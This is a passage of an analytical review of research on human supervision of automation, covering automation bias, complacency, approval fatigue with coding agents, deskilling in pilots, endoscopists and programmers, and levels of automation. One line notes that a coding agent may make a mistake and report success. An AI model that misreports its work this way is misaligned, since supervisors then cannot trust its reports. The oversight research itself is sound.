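Operators can also make mistakes when the correct information is on the screen. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or gauges went into the red. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not always right.

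The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing a problem because the aid did not announce it is an error of omission. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is an error of commission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

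The students followed the aid against gauges that they knew to be accurate, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. They estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors well. Skitka's explanation is partly that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) adds her comparison with social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group. People clap less loudly with others than alone, and an operator may treat the computer as another member of the team and so make less effort.

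Yet students did better with the aid overall, getting 88.67 events right against 83.68 without it. A student who followed the aid without ever checking a gauge would have got 88. The students' own checking therefore added almost nothing, because they caught some of the aid's errors but also got about five events wrong when the aid was right. The unaided students handled nearly all of the twelve events on which the aid failed. If the aided students had done as well on those twelve, they would have got about 95 right.

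Professionals also make errors of commission. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

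A pilot who acts on a computer's false fire message may not have looked at the other instruments, may have looked without taking in what they showed, or may have decided to trust the computer over them. Only the first is a failure to check, so requiring pilots to look at every instrument would not necessarily stop them from believing the message.

### When less checking makes sense

Checking takes time, so more of it is not always better. Suppose a supervisor reviews 500 of an agent's actions a day. The agent gets 1% of them wrong and the supervisor detects 80% of the errors, so five errors occur and one slips through. A better agent replaces it and gets only 0.2% wrong. Because the supervisor now sees fewer errors, they pay less attention and detect only 50%. On average, one error occurs each day and one slips through every two days.

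The supervisor is worse and the system is safer. With the better agent, the supervisor could even stop checking altogether, and no more errors would slip through than before. In general:

missed errors = actions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, while the share of errors that the supervisor missed rose from 20% to 50%, so the overall rate of missed errors halved. A study that measured only detection would show a decline but not this improvement.

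The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, though, and the verdict can reverse if a few are extremely costly. Suppose an ordinary error costs $100 to put right, but once in 50,000 actions, or every 100 days, the agent deletes a customer database at a cost of $1 million. The better agent makes fewer ordinary errors but deletes databases just as often. Over 100 days, the averages are:

| | Old agent, 80% detection | Better agent, 50% detection |
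|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 100 |
| Ordinary errors missed | 99.8 | 49.5 |
| Deletions missed | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of missed errors | $210,000 | $505,000 |

The supervisor misses half as many errors, but they cost more than twice as much. At these error rates, the better agent is more expensive once a deletion costs about 170 times as much as an ordinary error. This result depends on assuming that the agent's improvement did not extend to the serious errors and that the supervisor is no better at spotting a deletion than a typing mistake. If the better agent also deleted databases only a fifth as often, it would be cheaper despite the worse supervision.

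The same numbers can be used to work out how much checking is worthwhile. Spending one minute reading each action would take more than eight hours a day. If a minute costs $1 and a careful reading catches 80% of errors, each reading saves only about 16 cents in ordinary errors but another $16 on average by preventing deletions. A supervisor who encounters a deletion attempt once in 100 days has almost no chance of learning from experience that careful reading is worthwhile, because almost every day skimming will seem a better use of the time.

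Complacency is hard to judge after an accident because any supervisor who missed the error that caused it can look careless in hindsight. To show that the supervisor checked too little, an investigator would have to work out how much checking the known rate and consequences of errors had justified beforehand, and whether the job allowed time for it.

### Whether a fallible check is worth having

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that people stay alert when a machine is plainly unreliable but stop checking one that is right most of the time, and that training does little to change this. Once a machine is close to perfect, their inattention hardly matters because it makes almost no errors. The danger therefore comes from machines that are good enough to gain people's trust but not good enough to run unsupervised.

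They conclude that an organisation should not let a tool replace a person in a high-stakes decision unless the tool makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. Until then, the organisation can automate only the parts of the decision that a machine does almost perfectly. It can also use an obviously imperfect tool as an assistant, so that people keep thinking for themselves.

For example, New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, planned to let an algorithm approve straightforward claims. The algorithm was developed from 12 million earlier claims. It passed doubtful claims to staff and could not decline any itself, so nobody would have to check it for wrongful refusals. It could still approve claims that staff would have refused, but for an injured person that is much less harmful than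 a wrongful refusal.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who defends a mediocre tool by promising that a person will check it. Its claim about unreliable machines is less secure. Zerilli and colleagues cite studies in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable. But in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant, even if it was constantly low, so a tool that is wrong in a steady, familiar way might not keep people alert.

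They also switch between two standards, "better than human" and nearly perfect, which can be far apart. In one of their examples, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for legal experts, but was still wrong a quarter of the time. Whether a person should check such a tool depends on whether they can recognise its mistakes, and comparing average accuracy does not show this.

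A reviewer can also introduce errors. If a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents five. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of the 990 correct decisions, that adds about ten errors, for a total of about 15 instead of ten. The review would still be worth having if the machine's errors did much more harm than the reviewer's. For example, briefly delaying ten legitimate payments may be acceptable if it stops five fraudulent ones. To decide whether to keep the human check, an organisation therefore needs to know which errors the person catches, which ones the person introduces, and how much harm each kind does, as well as the overall accuracy.

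### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The task somewhat resembles Mackworth's test, in which the pointer moved 1,200 times in 20 minutes and skipped only twelve times. Vigilance experiments suggest that the number of requests could matter, because observers miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If this also applies to permission requests, users will check the few important ones less carefully when an agent asks about everything.

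The word "fatigue" may be misleading, however, because even a well-rested user might approve a request without reading it if the last 300 were harmless. That would be complacent if the requested actions could do serious damage, but otherwise it would be a sensible use of time. Automation bias may also contribute, since a request for permission is in effect a recommendation to approve. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so developers may approve the plan and pay little attention to the actions.

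A high approval rate, like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Code, is consistent with all of these explanations and does not show how many harmful requests users approve. An experimenter could measure this by mixing known harmful requests with harmless ones, then counting the harmful ones users approve and the harmless ones they refuse. Comparing the beginning and end of a session would test for a vigilance decrement, and varying the agent's earlier record would test for complacency. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no such experiment. Its evidence that people disengage from coding agents comes partly from users' own accounts, which make approval fatigue plausible but do not show how many harmful actions users approve because of it.

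If an agent asks for approval only for actions that it or another program classifies as risky, users will get fewer requests but may take the absence of a request to mean that nothing is wrong. Skitka's students were in a similar position when their aid failed to announce an event, and they missed 41% of those events even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. Someone who is doing other work while the agent runs is likely to miss more.

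Careless approvals may also affect later agents. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such training could reinforce poor oversight. If a developer uses approvals as training data, an action that somebody approved without reading counts as a good example.

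## Loss of skill through lack of practice

Supervisors who seldom do a task by hand may get worse at it, as Bainbridge predicted. Skill loss is a lasting decline in what a person can do without the machine, and unlike a lapse of awareness or attention, it remains when the person is alert and looking at the right display. A distracted pilot who misses a warning can respond once a colleague points it out, but pointing out a problem will not restore a pilot's forgotten ability to navigate without the computer.

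People use the word "deskilling" for three different situations. An expert's skill can fade from lack of use, and a refresher course may bring it back. A novice who has always had the machine's help may never acquire the skill, and a refresher course would not help. Other skills become unnecessary, such as changing paper charts in a control room that no longer uses them, and nobody is worse off for losing them. Researchers have to test the same people before and after a period without practice to show that a skill has faded. To show that novices are failing to acquire it, they have to compare people who learn with and without the machine.

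### What airline pilots forget

Without practice, some skills last much longer than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan instruments and move the controls well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and picturing the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

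Computers do much of the flying for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, the pilots flew fairly well with both off. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

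The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them practised, instead of the flight computer, and only one made no errors. All but one could still tune the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. When the airspeed readings went wrong, as they did on Air France 447, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. The pilots had noticed the problem but lacked the ability to work out what was wrong and respond.

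It is less clear that the pilots had ever been better at this, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for them. Three of the 16 recalled little training in interpreting puzzling instrument readings and may never have had the skill. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots were out of practice because they had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating. But some of the errors may instead have been lapses of attention during the test.

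### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its introduction. The 19 doctors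 had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could happen by chance if those centres had just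 had an unusually good few months.

Fading skill is a doubtful explanation because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, which is a lot of practice, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the old rate without it, though that difference could be chance. Busier clinics, different patients, or doctors searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off would explain a drop in both kinds of examination. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused. Doctors could reverse such a change in effort much faster than a loss of skill.

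### Later studies of colonoscopy

Other studies have not found the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre, where half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection without AI did not fall, and doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a stronger design. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for which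 doctor did each examination, the rates before and after AI were about the same. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it but apparently did not change their skill without it.

This is good evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to 24% in their odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so doctors could have become worse at finding very small ones without the Norwegian study detecting it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill through AI in only one study, the Polish one.

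### Whether programmers learn less with AI

Programmers who learn with AI might never acquire a skill in the first place, and there is evidence of this harm from randomized experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster on average.

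The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug. Finding errors in code is also much of the job of supervising a coding agent.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the AI. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the seven may have been keener to learn from the start.

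*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent wrote for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate code in less time, but did much worse on questions about it. All the students then had to extend their programs using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. But among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This last comparison is weaker than the others because random assignment does not make those students alike in ability.

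Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school students, an ordinary AI tutor improved their performance in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice performance even more, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Fan concludes that the effect varies with how the help is designed, and that the evidence is not enough to say whether AI helps or harms learning across whole populations.

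An employer who looks only at finished work could easily miss a loss of learning. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with AI than they did afterwards without it. A survey of developers described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) gives some idea of which practice is disappearing. Developers reported that when they worked with AI, they read less documentation and stepped through code with a debugger less often. They also reported losing track of what their code was supposed to do more often. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before, so they may still be getting practice of a different kind.

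### When losing a skill makes work less safe

A decline in skill reduces safety only if someone will need the skill, cannot recover it in time and has no substitute for it. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail meets all three conditions, because there is no time to retrain and the automation may rely on the same faulty readings. By contrast, a clinic whose AI breaks down can often postpone an examination, and a programmer whose AI service goes down can usually wait for it to come back.

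People also need skill when the machine hasn't broken down. A programmer may need to debug while the agent is working normally, because the agent has made a mistake and reported success. Automated tests or a second agent could substitute for the programmer's skill if they catch the mistake. They are a poor substitute if whatever caused the mistake also affects them, as when both agents misread the same ambiguous instruction.

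A loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose an AI system raises a clinic's detection rate by 5 percentage points when it is on, but reliance on it lowers the doctors' unaided rate by 6. If the AI is off for 2% of examinations, the clinic gains 4.9 points from the AI and loses 0.12 from the decline in skill, for a net gain of about 4.8. The clinic would do worse than before only if the AI were off for more than about 45% of examinations. If the AI adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, any loss of skill makes the clinic worse off.

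Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who let AI spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

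The detection rate is also an imperfect measure of safety. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas found per unaided examination barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that finding more tiny adenomas may do little to prevent cancer. They noted that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that there were only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, differences between patients were a likelier explanation than missed cancers. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September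 2026, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

### How much unaided practice, and at what cost

The obvious remedy is to switch the machine off sometimes. The best evidence on how often to do this comes from aviation, though it is rough. The 1971 experiment found that cognitive skills had already declined after four months, and the rules Casner and colleagues describe allow pilots at most six months of inactivity before they fly on instruments again. Both figures apply to people who stop flying altogether. Pilots who supervise a computer every day get some practice, but it is unclear how much that helps.

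The kind of practice matters too. Many of the pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept following the flight director. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to maintain instrument scanning skills. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments during recurrent training handled the failures no better than the others, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots could follow the computer's work more actively, but they doubt that people can do this reliably when the computer seldom fails.

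Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. They don't propose a schedule. The studies give little basis for one, because doctors in both Poland and Japan did about half of their examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell.

Doctors who switch off AI to practise on real patients could miss some polyps. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than they did before using it. Practising on a simulator avoids this risk, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive flying skills.

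For programmers, maintaining skills mostly takes time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who asked the AI only about concepts took 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who had it write everything. The difference is small relative to the gain in quiz scores, if the approach caused that gain. But the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those in today's agents, which can save far more time on longer tasks. Employers may therefore prefer short exercises in finding unfamiliar bugs to having programmers do such tasks by hand. None of these experiments tested how often a programmer would need the exercises.

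## Dividing the work between human and machine

Supervisors' awareness and skill depend partly on which tasks they still do themselves. Human factors researchers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks people do and which machines do. The earliest methods compared people with machines task by task. Later methods ranked how much of a decision the machine takes over, and then split each task into stages.

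### What people and machines do better

In 1951 a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about the relative strengths of people and machines, which researchers now call the Fitts list. The group thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long after learning them, inferring general rules from particular cases, and exercising judgement. It thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who takes the list literally automates everything that machines do better.

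Some entries are now outdated. The report stated that nobody had managed to build a machine capable of inductive reasoning, yet AI systems now routinely infer general patterns from examples. Fitts's group warned that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, but many engineers later treated the list as a set of rules.

Updating the list's entries would not answer the deeper objections to it. Nehemiah Jordan pointed out in 1963 that if engineers can describe a human task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine to do it, so the comparison tends to lead to removing the person. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that the list assumes a designer can move a task from person to machine without changing the rest of the job. When a computer takes over navigation, for example, pilots must then program and check it.

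In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a theory of which tasks engineers automate, not a method for deciding which ones they should. Engineers automate a task once a machine does it better than a person, because there is little point in doing so earlier. This is probably a fair description of what engineers do, but Bainbridge criticised that practice, which leaves people with whatever machines cannot yet do.

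### Ten levels and four stages

The Fitts list gives each task either to the person or to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
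5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer presents, levels 5 and 6 in what the person must do to stop it, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale covers only the decision and the action, not who gathered the information or worked out what it meant.

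Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital computer might diagnose patients automatically and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor.

Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for a ranking that combines stages and levels. If two systems are otherwise alike, the one with a higher level at some stage, or with automation at a later stage, has the higher degree. But some pairs cannot be ranked, such as a system that fully automates diagnosis but recommends nothing and one that gives weak help with both diagnosis and recommendation, because nobody knows how much extra diagnosis is equivalent to a little advice.

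An experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology shows how the classification works. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits by itself, but nine malfunctions could occur, such as a blocked valve or a faulty sensor. When the alarm came on, the student had to identify the cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute that the repair took. Some students did all of this alone, and the others had one of three aids:

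| Stage | No aid | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Acting aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Alarm; student opens readings | Alarm; student opens readings | Alarm; student opens readings | Alarm; student opens readings |
| Analysing it | Student | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Choosing an action | Student | Student | Computer recommends | Computer recommends |
| Carrying it out | Student | Student | Student | Computer, if student confirms |

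The advice aid is at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the acting aid is at level 5. The student could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings.

All three aids improved performance and reduced workload, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. When the aids broke down, only students who had used the aid that took action had trouble returning to manual control. Complacency and automation bias appeared with every aid, even those that gave the computer less to do.

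### What eighteen experiments found

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and to worsen performance when it failed. Wickens named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

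Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. They gave manual control a rank of 0 and each higher degree of automation a higher rank. Then they ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. To measure how well the two rankings agreed, they used Kendall's tau, which without ties is:

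τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an experiment compares manual control, a diagnosis aid and an advice aid, and people do significantly better with the advice aid than in the other two conditions, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs of conditions are in the expected order and one is tied, so tau is 0.82 with the usual correction for ties.

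Onnasch and colleagues averaged tau across the experiments, with these results:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | < .001 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the costs. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they checked for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but with ordinary two-tailed tests only the result for routine performance would have been significant. The ranks also discard the size of each effect, so a designer cannot use the correlations to estimate how much slower a recovery will be. Because the method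 counts every non-significant difference as a tie, it can easily miss a real effect in a small experiment.

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no degree of automation is best in general, because each increase seems to bring some benefit and some risk. This contradicted earlier advice, based partly on Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, that a medium level offers most of the benefit with few drawbacks.

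### Whether choosing is the critical step

Some increases in automation may be riskier than others. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action. In these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68 and the correlation with performance after failure fell to −.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore suggested a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting actions. They proposed that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, much as people remember words they produce better than words they read. A designer worried about failures should therefore automate the analysis if necessary but leave operators some part in deciding and acting.

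The −.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown (−.82 and −1), and both come from Manzey's group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, difficulty appeared with the aid that acted but not with the aid that gave advice. The important boundary in that experiment was therefore between choosing an action and carrying it out, one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests.

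Endsley and Kaber's experiment with coloured boxes, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also suggests that who carries out actions matters more, since automating that step made recovery worse. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying task in which the computer found and identified targets. People responded faster to a monitoring task when they controlled the release of weapons than when the computer did. People who controlled the release both decided on it and carried it out, so the result cannot show which of the two mattered.

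At least one experiment found the opposite. In a study by Lorenz and colleagues that Manzey and colleagues review, people recovered better after using an aid that acted unless they vetoed it than after using one that only advised them. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because a mistake would take effect unless they stopped it. But the veto had a time limit, which put them under different pressure and makes the comparison unreliable.

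All this supports keeping operators active in some part of the response, though it does not settle which part.

### The dispute over professionals

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four experiments tested anyone else. One used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, another used a futuristic task that overlapped only partly with the participants' experience, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Across these four experiments, the trade-off hardly appeared. The correlation for the air traffic controllers, for example, was zero on every measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis might help to predict the performance of students after a few hours' training, but not of professionals in complex workplaces.

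They are right that the sample was narrow, but four small experiments are poor evidence that the effect is absent. Endsley later pointed out that one had six participants and another had three per condition.

Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots also supports the trade-off more strongly than the correlations indicate. Pilots in a realistic simulator dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report that both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Onnasch and colleagues' measure of performance after failure covered only complete breakdowns, so it left out the pilots' results with wrong advice. Those results are probably the best evidence from professionals that automating the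 choice of response carries an extra risk.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also doubt that levels of automation describe anything real in a complex plant. They reanalysed a 1998 experiment in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. They tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often and how long the automatic controllers, protections and programs had been active, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Without a reliable way to tell which systems are highly automated, a designer cannot apply findings about high automation.

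*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a separate test of the trade-off, based on a simulator experiment with licensed nuclear operators. Eight crews followed procedures on a computer system whose share of the work varied across four conditions. During a routine test, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. The stuck valve caused trouble again when a disturbance followed and the reactor shut down automatically. The crews' awareness rose with automation, although it was predicted to fall, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed measurably.

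Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, admitted that the 2014 analysis lacked professionals, but raised five objections to the new experiment:

- The valve failed, while the procedure system itself kept working and may have helped crews to deal with the valve.
- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
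- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to detect an effect.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios. The larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and again found none. The objection about the valve is also open to question. The procedure system could not go past the step where the valve had stuck, so for the crew the automation had in effect stopped. Endsley accepted the other four objections but thought the valve failure was a realistic example of how automation fails.

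But a procedure that stops at a faulty step draws attention to the fault, unlike an aid that recommends the wrong response to ice. This difference could explain why the nuclear crews coped and the pilots did not, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of failure. The objection to the awareness questionnaire also seems strong, since an operator who has to act needs to know the valve's position.

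An earlier nuclear experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe found that automated procedures helped in routine work, and it found no drop in performance after failures. But the experiment was small, and most of its participants were engineers who worked alone. A trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after failures remains unproved for experienced crews. Plant managers who want to know how their crews would cope will have to make the automation fail in a simulator, sometimes by stopping and sometimes by giving wrong instructions.

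Researchers disagree about whether to keep the levels of automation in the meantime. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommended using them to sketch possible divisions of work at the start of a design, then predicting in detail how people will respond and testing prototypes. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that enough data for such predictions will ever exist, and think the concept itself is flawed. The levels still seem useful for describing a design, and Kaber's later steps would catch some of the mistakes caused by using them to make predictions.

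### When high automation pays

Even a reliable trade-off would not make high automation a mistake, because failures may be rare. Suppose a plant is choosing between two systems, with costs in thousands of dollars. For every 1,000 operations, low automation costs 10 to run and 5 for each failure. High automation costs only 4 to run, but each failure costs 20 because operators take longer to recover. If *f* is the number of failures per 1,000 operations:

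low automation = 10 + 5*f*

high automation = 4 + 20*f*

The costs are equal when 6 = 15*f*, so high automation is cheaper below 0.4 failures per 1,000 operations, or one in 2,500. At 0.2 failures per 1,000, high automation costs 8 and the alternative costs 11. At one failure per 1,000, they cost 24 and 15. In general, the break-even failure rate is the saving in routine costs divided by the extra cost of each failure under high automation.

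A short trial cannot show whether a system's failure rate is above or below 0.4 per 1,000 operations. If the true rate were exactly 0.4, about two in three trials of 1,000 operations would have no failures. The plant would need about 7,500 consecutive operations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was lower.

The break-even rate can also change after the plant has made its choice. If operators lose skill over the years and recover from failures more slowly, so that the cost of a failure under high automation rises from 20 to 35, the rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A system that was cheaper when the plant bought it could then become more expensive without failing more often. The plant could compare this added cost with the cost of regular practice.

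The calculation also assumes that both systems fail equally often. If low automation fails once per 1,000 operations, it costs 15. High automation is cheaper as long as it fails fewer than 0.55 times per 1,000 operations.

### When the machine is better than the person

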